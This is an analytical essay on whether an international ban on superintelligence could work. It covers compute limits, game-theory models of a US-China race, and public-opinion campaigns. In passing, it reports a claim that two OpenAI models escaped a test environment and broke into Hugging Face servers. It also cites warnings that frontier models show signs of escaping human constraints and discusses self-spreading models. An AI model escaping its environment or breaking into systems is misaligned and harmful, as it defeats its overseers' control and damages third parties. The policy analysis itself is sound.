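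The MIRI draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is the kind of definition the lawyer dislikes. But nobody has to prove that a particular model meets this definition. Another clause requires inspectors to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so in practice a breach means exceeding a numerical limit.

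Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If the law relied on testing finished models, any dangerous model would already exist by the time it was tested. Training compute is easier to limit because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it during training. But it is a crude guide to danger, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability.

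AI companies have been discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on levels of loss and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures. He finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company that kept to the limit could still make its models much better at science or programming.

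Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal structure what it has learned and how it will behave. If this research succeeded, a law could eventually refer to dangerous abilities directly. Koonin, despite his doubts about control, wants public money for it. For now, a workable ban would have to use compute or a similar measure, and set the limit low enough to allow for error.

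### How long a compute limit would last

A low limit also provides time, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model keeps falling. Suppose that with today's methods a model becomes dangerous once its training takes *D* operations, and that a treaty forbids anything above one hundredth of that. If progress divides the compute required by *r* every year, then after *t* years a dangerous model needs only *D*/*r*ᵗ operations. The limit stops working when this figure has fallen a hundredfold, which happens after

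*t* = ln(100) / ln(*r*) years.

Barnett cites estimates of *r* that range from 3 to 60. The limit lasts 4.2 years if *r* is 3, 2.6 years at an intermediate rate of 6, and 1.1 years at 60. Setting the limit 10,000 times below the danger level instead of 100 would only double each of these periods.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, as the MIRI draft allows. But they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without registering them, since a dangerous model could be trained on fewer and fewer chips. Eventually the rules would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

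The other way to make a limit last is to slow progress, which is why the draft restricts research. The estimates of *r* come from a period when thousands of well-paid people were trying to make training more efficient. If a treaty reduced the rate to 1.2, a hundredfold margin would last about 25 years. The control on research therefore affects how long the treaty lasts more than exactly where the limit is set, but it is also the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress.

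Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the margin is narrower than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The next day on LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored projects may be close to training dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most", and that the implications depend entirely on how much compute the dangerous abilities require.

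Both points are reasonable. By MIRI's figures, though, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four months, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. The same run would take 16 H100s about 200 years. So Kaplan's figures don't show that compute limits have already failed. But 10²⁶ is 100 times the limit in the MIRI draft. If models at today's frontier are close to being dangerous, the treaty would start with the hundredfold margin in the example above and, without effective limits on research, might last between one and four years. The authors expect reliable on-chip monitoring to take about that long to develop.

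### Changes that governments could not undo

The MIRI draft assumes that people can safely keep using existing models. It bases this on the AI of August 2025, which did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The draft warns that if a model could do a large share of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Anthropic says AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If this continues, inspectors would need to know what existing models are working on, and watching human researchers would achieve much less.

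Controlling inference is far harder than controlling training because inference needs so few chips. As Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a handful. To control inference, a treaty would have to cover the small groups of chips in ordinary offices and universities that the 16-chip limit was meant to exempt.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

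| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer inference | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing its weights; releasing one that can run and spread on its own | | |
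| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of deterrence |

All five developments in the first column are technical, and three of the five political ones are reversible. The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no formula for them. His institute, MIRI, regards preventing superintelligence until people can build it safely as the only acceptable policy, so its researchers have a reason to stress urgency. But many of the entries are weaknesses in a treaty that Barnett helped to write, and the reasons for the first column are easy to follow. For example, no government can make everyone forget a cheaper way to train a model once researchers have published it.

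The same is true of open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. After thousands of people have copied a model, enforcing a ban on it would mean searching for the files and for every small group of chips able to run them. Barnett thinks that if a dangerous model were released this way, it could become effectively impossible to stop people using it.

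Keeping the weights secret would help less than it seems to. Training a large model usually involves storing many copies of it on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even if a company deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, which is why he rates merely developing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

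The timing of public belief therefore matters as well as its strength. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that frightened leaders would accept inspectors and stand up to AI companies. Those changes belong to the political rows of the table, and leaders could make them even after years of refusal. But leaders could not recall published weights or restore an efficiency margin that had already gone. If only a disaster could convince them, it might come from a model that anyone could by then run. They also could not count on a clear warning, because nobody knows how to tell in advance which model or shipment of chips will make it too late for a limit to work.

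Governments could keep the option of a ban open even if they don't yet believe they need one. Barnett recommends that they trace AI chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for research into monitoring, and require developers to report what their models can do. These steps would not halt AI development and would cost relatively little. Even a government that thought superintelligence only possibly dangerous would have good reason to take them, provided it acted before the chips and methods spread too far.

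## Would rival states keep to a limit?

Counting chips would achieve little if the governments that own them decided to break the agreement. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. It holds that America must slow AI development before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control, but that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many people who defended American strategy to him began by admitting that they were not experts on China. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the two countries swapped.

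Whether the other side would slow down depends partly on what it would gain by breaking a limit and partly on what its leaders think would happen to them if they broke it.

### The case that states would cheat

Koonin writes that in the history of international regulation, "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not." He thinks climate agreements have failed because cutting emissions immediately costs particular industries and voters money, while any benefits arrive slowly and go to every country, including those that did nothing. He expects AI to be harder still to limit, because it brings military power as well as income. A country with the most advanced AI has better intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, so a government that obeyed a limit while its rival ignored it would put its own security at risk. Governments would also be more tempted to cheat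 as AI became more decisive in war.

Koonin also thinks a treaty would burden countries unequally, restraining only those that worried him least. Open research and independent courts would make a democracy comply publicly, while an authoritarian state with secret programmes could choose whether to comply.

The comparison with climate fails on the important question of who suffers the damage. A country that keeps burning coal gets all the profit and suffers only a small part of the damage, but if superintelligence kills everyone, the people of the country that built it die too. Koonin counts what a state would give up by obeying a limit, but not what it might lose by winning the race. This omission matters only if leaders believe in the danger. A government that thinks AI is powerful but controllable faces roughly the choice he describes.

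*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research organisation. It argues that China wants international controls for two reasons. First, China intends to sign and then cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies obey. Second, it is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The paper puts the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". It calls for the United States to deny China chips, factory equipment and expertise, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

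Their two reasons are in tension. If a limit helps China by holding America back, China has a reason not to cheat, because getting caught could make the limit collapse. Their policy of denying China chips also needs some of the monitoring they consider hopeless in a treaty, since America has to know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg describe an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to rent restricted chips through cloud services. But they are right that a treaty without inspection would favour whichever government found it easier to ignore its promises. Koonin's colleague Ferguson accepts that the rivalry is dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion, that the two powers need a détente built on AI arms control.

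### The reply that nobody would gain

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people who expect a state to break the limit are imagining leaders who don't understand the threat. They argue that a leader who expected superintelligence to kill his own children would gain nothing by building it in secret, and would want to help catch anyone else who tried. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die.

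This reply works only if leaders are almost certain of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to build it. They think the real odds are far worse, but many researchers disagree. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5 per cent, although forecasts of other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are higher. A leader who accepted typical expert opinion might therefore face the gamble that Yudkowsky and Soares admit a state could take.

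Under the proposal, a coalition of major powers would deter leaders who remain unconvinced by threatening to use military force as a last resort. The proposal cites as a precedent the American strike of June 2025, an attempt to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. It says the coalition should make its threats very clear so that nobody miscalculates and it doesn't have to carry them out.

Such threats could work against a small state, which would have to get its chips from the coalition's suppliers and could not hope to win a war. They would be much less credible between the United States and China, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have. Years of pressure also failed to stop North Korea from building the bomb. North Korea could build it and survive because a nuclear weapon is harmless until somebody fires it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence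 would kill people without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, so deterrence would have to prevent anyone from building it.

Threats could also start the war they were meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival states may disagree about who is ahead. If one seemed close to a decisive advantage, the others might be quick to attack in a crisis, even if their fears were unjustified. A coalition that had promised to destroy secret projects would have to act on similarly uncertain evidence.

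### How frightened would a state have to be?

Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad losing control of AI would have to seem before a self-interested state chose to pause. Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two are also at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two states each decide whether to race or pause, and five quantities determine what they get:

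- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the other state. It is zero when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely scores 1, and one that loses to a safe winner scores 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them built the AI. It uses the same scale, so if *C* is 2, the harm is twice as large as the benefit of a safe win.
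- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning. The higher it is, the less they help.
- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

Racing also makes a state more likely to win. Roussel and colleagues measure this boost by *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. It will pause in response to a pause if

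*C* ≥ *W* × *L* × (1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and it will pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* × *L* × (eᴮ − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Suppose the states are level (*L* = 0.5), the winner takes everything, and σ = 0.2. Then *B* is 0.75, and a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. The first threshold is 0.5 × 0.528/0.15 − 1, or about 0.76. The second is 0.85 × 0.5 × 1.117/0.15 − 1, or about 2.16.

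If *C* is below 0.76, both states race. Both would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that a race cannot be stopped. If *C* is between 0.76 and 2.16, each state will pause if the other does and race if the other races. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, both pausing and both racing, and the states have to coordinate to reach the better one, which is both pausing. If *C* is above 2.16, each state pauses whatever the other does.

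A fourth outcome appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It has less need to take risks, so it pauses whatever its rival does once *C* reaches 0.70. The state behind won't pause too until *C* reaches 1.57. Between those values, a careful leader faces a reckless rival, which is close to what Dodge and Hochberg fear from China. But China may be catching up. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese survey of AI development and governance, Zhou (2026) says that China's lag at the frontier continues to shrink, and cites a Chinese model that ranked fourth of 189 in an independent assessment. If the two countries drew level, the model predicts that China would be less tempted to cut corners and America more tempted.

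The thresholds vary a great deal with the assumptions. These are the results for two level states, changing one number at a time:

| Assumptions | Pauses if its rival does, from *C* = | Pauses regardless, from *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, *W* = 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Less uncertainty, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Safer racing, *s* = 0.95 | 1.21 | 1.70 |

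Halving σ has the largest effect, and nobody knows its true value. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, so there is no chance that both fail.

The last row is a misleading test of the 5 per cent gamble because the model ties speed to danger, so a state that takes only a third of the risk also gets only a third of the boost. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk but still raised the chance of winning to 68 per cent, the thresholds would be about 4.3 and 9.6. In the case Yudkowsky and Soares describe, racing is certain to end in disaster. Both thresholds would then fall below zero, and neither state would race even if it thought losing control was no worse than total defeat.

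*W* may be smaller than governments assume. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that an AI race has no finish line and that leads soon disappear because competitors copy each other. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have remained hard to copy for decades, but they depend more on factories and manufacturing experience than on published ideas.

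This argument is good for today's AI but less convincing for superintelligence, which Arbel and Tokson accept could bring enormous strategic advantages. If the first superintelligence could stop anyone from building a second, a four-month lead would be decisive. They doubt that self-improving AI would get so far ahead that quickly, because it would still need chips and electricity. If they are wrong, *W* is close to 1 for the technology a ban would cover, even if it is low for chatbots.

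### A pause that somebody still wins

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses stays in the contest. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, so two evenly matched states that pause each have a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory. This may be a fair model of a moratorium that ends once somebody solves the safety problem, but it is a poor model of a permanent ban, under which neither state ever builds superintelligence.

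It also explains why a sufficiently frightened state in the model pauses even if its rival doesn't. By working carefully, it keeps a 32 per cent chance of beating its reckless rival, and if it wins, everyone is safe. A state that had actually stopped would have no chance of winning but would still face the same risk of extinction from its rival's AI.

An essay on LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, starts from the assumption that nobody builds anything during a mutual pause. If one state builds superintelligence, it either wins or causes doom for everyone. Building alone is then a bad bet once the probability of doom exceeds

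value of winning/(value of winning + harm of doom).

The threshold probability of doom is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race becomes a coordination game. By this calculation, a 5 per cent chance of extinction would deter a leader who thought extinction more than 19 times as bad as winning was good.

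This condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because leaders don't necessarily weigh the outcomes as their citizens would. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might offer a ruler the chance to escape death from old age. An elderly autocrat who believed this could rationally accept a risk that would be terrible for his country.

In this version, a state whose rival is already building prefers to build too, despite its fear, unless doom is completely certain. It might at least be the one that succeeds. The essay concludes that an agreement is possible in principle and that "the hard part is verification and assurance." Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model but mention that it could affect whether a moratorium is feasible.

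### Fear and trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, uses a simpler model. Two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is sure to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting it later. (This *B* is not the speed boost above.) If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss, *c*, from the extra danger.

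Accelerating alone therefore brings a gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is greater, they are in a coordination game. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.4. The gain is 0.1 × 60, or 6, so a shared cost above 6 makes cooperation stable.

Mutual acceleration remains stable too, however great the potential harm. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger, and the other would only reduce its own chance of being first by holding back. This is the main difference from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a state that is afraid enough pauses on its own.

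With the same payoffs, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than the gain divided by the shared cost, *c*. If the gain is 6 and the cost is 12, that threshold is 50 per cent. If the cost is 60, it is 10 per cent. So the more a government fears the technology, the less it needs to trust the other side, but it always needs some trust. Inspections could provide that trust, and they would not have to be perfect if both governments were badly frightened.

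Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI and end the race. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Both have reason to take this threat seriously while AGI seems distant and steady development brings large benefits. As AGI gets closer, they have less future cooperation to lose, and the prize for a final sprint matters more. The threat is also useless if a country can accelerate without the other noticing.

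Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that America wants to race because it assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states want to survive, and that these same assumptions imply a race would risk a great-power war and a loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model includes existential risks that build up over time. These papers agree on the logic partly because they use related assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that governments see the danger this way.

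### When governments disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a known fact and leave differing beliefs to later work. This is their most important omission for the claim that belief would make a limit hold. Suppose two evenly matched states with the original settings disagree, and one puts *C* at 5 and the other at 0.5. The first pauses whatever its rival does, and the second races and wins 68 per cent of the time, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster when it does. If the first state put *C* at 1.5, it would race too, because it would know its rival was racing. Convincing only one government therefore produces either a one-sided pause or a race between a frightened state and a confident one. A mutual pause is stable only if both governments are convinced and each knows that the other is.

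Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls, international summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as evidence that governments are becoming more worried. Most of this evidence comes from the West, and some of it no longer holds, since President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Arbel and Tokson quote his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making AI pursue the goals people intend. In the model's terms, Hegseth was saying that *C* is still below the threshold.

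Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger more openly than Thompson's argument suggests. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), though some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

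The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan asks for firm red lines and human control of AI, but also for room for industry to experiment, and does not call for a slowdown. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan blames unilateral export controls for the mistrust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

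An earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), took the same line. Zhong wrote it in July, after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong says that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and blames America's market-led approach for giving too little attention to safety, but says the answer is certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI.

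Others in China differ in how much they worry about AI. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in an interview on superintelligence, published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) with a note that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's. In September, when several American researchers were warning of human extinction, Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist thinks Beijing's more immediate worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control".

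Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn America against provoking it into doing so. This could make a ban easier to negotiate, since China would be giving up something it was not yet pursuing. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to fear it, and may see a strict limit on computing as an American attempt to keep China poor and weak.

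Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. Dodge and Hochberg read China's proposals for global governance as an attempt to write the rules, and a government with that aim might well exaggerate its concern. Governments reveal more by what they allow their companies to do. Zhou reports that three leading Chinese companies have published the weights of their strongest models, and presents this as a national success. A government that thought such models were close to threatening human survival would have strong reason to prevent their release. American policy doesn't suggest that belief either, since Washington has also let companies publish weights and relies on them to police themselves.

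In November 2026, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs. His treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting gave little more detail. The *Qiushi* essay proposes starting with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Koonin would accept narrow agreements against fully autonomous weapons, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Cooperating in these areas could help each side learn how the other behaves. But most of them would require little sacrifice from either country, and by Koonin's rule, a state that keeps such promises may still break one that requires more.

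## How could public belief make a control enforceable?

To pause AI development, a government would have to pass a law and then make its own companies obey it, although some of them expect to earn billions from the work it would forbid. Game theorists who model an AI race usually leave out these steps and treat each country as a single player that can simply decide to pause. Campaigners for a ban think public belief could get such a law passed and obeyed. In their view, voters who understood the danger would push politicians to legislate, and a company whose staff and customers feared superintelligence would struggle to build it in secret.

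### The campaigners' plan

The most detailed account of how this would work comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international prohibition on artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour work backwards from that prohibition. Officials in the executive branch would have to negotiate it, and they seldom take bold positions on their own. They respond to colleagues, relatives, the news, legislators and the election results they expect. If enough of these influences pushed them towards a ban, it could become one of a country's top priorities.

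Miotti and colleagues think awareness would have to be widespread, because officials can ignore a demand from one small faction. They think it would also have to be about extinction in particular, because a ban requires large sacrifices and people who only vaguely dislike AI would settle for something weaker. They think the environmental movement, for example, made its cause very prominent but often failed to get good policies because it lacked focus. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes and now works only on extinction.

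ControlAI believes the main obstacle is ignorance, since most of the lawmakers it meets have never heard anyone explain the risk. Its plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is therefore to write policies against superintelligence and then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists. ControlAI (2026) reported that about half the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that discloses a potential conflict of interest, reports that about three full-time advisers won 125 signatories in sixteen months.

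That is a lot of support for so small a team, but these lawmakers did not endorse a ban. The British campaign statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and asks the government for the "binding regulation" it had promised for the most powerful systems, which a lawmaker could support while still opposing a ban. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also probably more open to the argument than those who don't.

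A commenter on ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that the real obstacle is a conflict of interests. Miotti and colleagues expect little conflict because extinction would harm everyone, whatever their wealth or party. But the heads of AI companies know this argument well and keep building AI, so information alone has not stopped them. It may have more effect on legislators, who have less money at stake.

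The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, would instead give the public a veto over building superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition that stays in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't explain how the public would get the prohibition passed.

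The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives one other aim, to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. The choice of signatories fits that aim. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon alongside President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A politician in either party who sees both names learns that they can oppose superintelligence without joining the other side.

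### Where the plan could fail

For public belief to stop a company, it has to become an issue that people vote on, then pressure on politicians, then a law, then an agency with money and staff, and finally obedience. Each step can fail separately:

| Step | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Belief makes AI salient | People agree that AI is dangerous but care more about prices, jobs or health care |
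| Salience creates electoral pressure | The main parties take the same position, or voters choose between them on other grounds |
| Pressure produces a law | Companies lobby against it, or legislators pass something weaker and claim success |
| The law leads to funded enforcement | Legislators announce heavy penalties but pay for few inspectors |
| Enforcement produces compliance | The gain from cheating is greater than the expected penalty, or the work moves abroad |

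If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, all five would succeed only 17 per cent of the time. Even at 90 per cent each, the figure would be 59 per cent. These calculations treat the steps as independent, which is too pessimistic if a very frightened public would make all of them easier. Miotti and colleagues put their chance of success at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year and 30 per cent with $500 million, and say these figures are mostly gut feeling. The barriers they considered include making superintelligence one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries.

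Concern is also hard to turn into electoral pressure. About 2 per cent of ControlAI's subscribers contact a lawmaker when it asks them to. With a $50 million budget, it hopes to have 2 million supporters within a year, so at that rate one appeal might produce 40,000 messages. Spread evenly, that would be about 75 for each member of Congress, which a busy office could easily overlook. ControlAI would therefore concentrate on a few states, perhaps those that decide presidential elections.

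Politicians can respond to public belief before an election, because they act on what they think voters will want. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interpreted the senator's bill as a sign that he sees an audience for much tougher AI policy, though it was unclear how many of his colleagues agreed.

Campaigners give less attention to funding a law's enforcement. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the Yale social psychologist Tyler (2024) observes that politicians are drawn to severe punishments partly because they cost less than surveillance. He describes a publicised crackdown on drunken driving that reduced offences until drivers realised they were still unlikely to be caught. An alarmed legislature could make the same mistake with AI by announcing long prison sentences but hiring few inspectors.

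### Does public opinion change policy?

Political scientists have studied how public opinion affects law for decades, mostly in the United States. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies and found that opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was greater on issues the public cared more about. In 2006 he argued that such estimates are too high, because researchers tend to choose issues the public already cares about. His findings support ControlAI's plan only if superintelligence becomes an issue the public cares about.

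Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They found that the preferences of people with middling incomes had almost no independent effect on policy, after accounting for the preferences of high-income people and organised interest groups. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years.

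Critics of Gilens and Page point out that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. The two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78 in the data Gilens and Page used. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to show that their statistical model could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent.

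The dispute matters less for AI if rich and middle-income people are equally afraid of it. Gilens and Page's other main finding, that American government makes any change difficult, is more troubling for a ban and doesn't depend on separating the two groups. Even when about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. A ban on superintelligence would be a large change with rich opponents. Without effective controls on research, a compute limit might last about four years, so a ban with public support could pass at the normal speed of American politics and still come too late.

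None of these researchers studied a case in which most voters thought their own lives were at stake. Governments can act much faster in an emergency, as they did in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. But people could see others dying of Covid-19, whereas campaigners want superintelligence banned before it has killed anyone.

### Why private belief is not enough

A belief has little political effect if people keep it to themselves. People who think they will lose friends or a job over their real opinion often express a safer one, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Support for the status quo then looks stronger than it is, which makes speaking out seem even riskier. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

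Something similar may be happening among AI researchers. When the Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 statement on extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*, it acknowledged that concerns about the most severe risks can be "difficult to voice". Miotti and colleagues say that many researchers at AI companies talk about extinction at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area and plan their lives around it, but say nothing in public. This is an anecdote from campaigners. Social pressure can also work in the opposite direction, since sceptics may keep quiet in circles where nearly everyone is afraid of AI.

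The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that whether a whole group acts can depend on a few people. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two, so the person with a threshold of 2 follows, and eventually all 100 have acted. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act.

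The two groups have almost the same average threshold, 49.5 and 49.51, so pollsters could hardly distinguish them. Yet everybody acts in one group and only one person acts in the other. This makes public silence weak evidence that people are content, and the same is true of widespread private alarm as evidence that they are about to act.

This is why campaigners collect signatures, which show people with high thresholds how many others have already acted. Miotti and colleagues say that each lawmaker who supports them publicly makes it easier for the next. They may be right, but the growth in signatures doesn't prove it, because the total would rise anyway as ControlAI briefed more people. If the claim is true, the share of briefed lawmakers who sign should rise over time, and an overall rate of one in two doesn't show whether it has.

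Granovetter's model also assumes that people can see how many others have acted and care only about the number. But people pay more attention to some people than others. An AI researcher might ignore 50 MPs but be greatly influenced by one respected colleague who resigned.

### Convincing leaders instead

Some supporters of a ban think a mass movement is unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, focus on the leaders of the major powers. A few leaders are quicker to convince than an electorate, and they control the armies, intelligence agencies and export licences that enforcement would need. In countries without free elections, the leaders may be the only people who need convincing.

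Governments can already act quickly against AI companies when officials regard a model as a security threat, without waiting for a popular movement. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both. The controls restricted who could use finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

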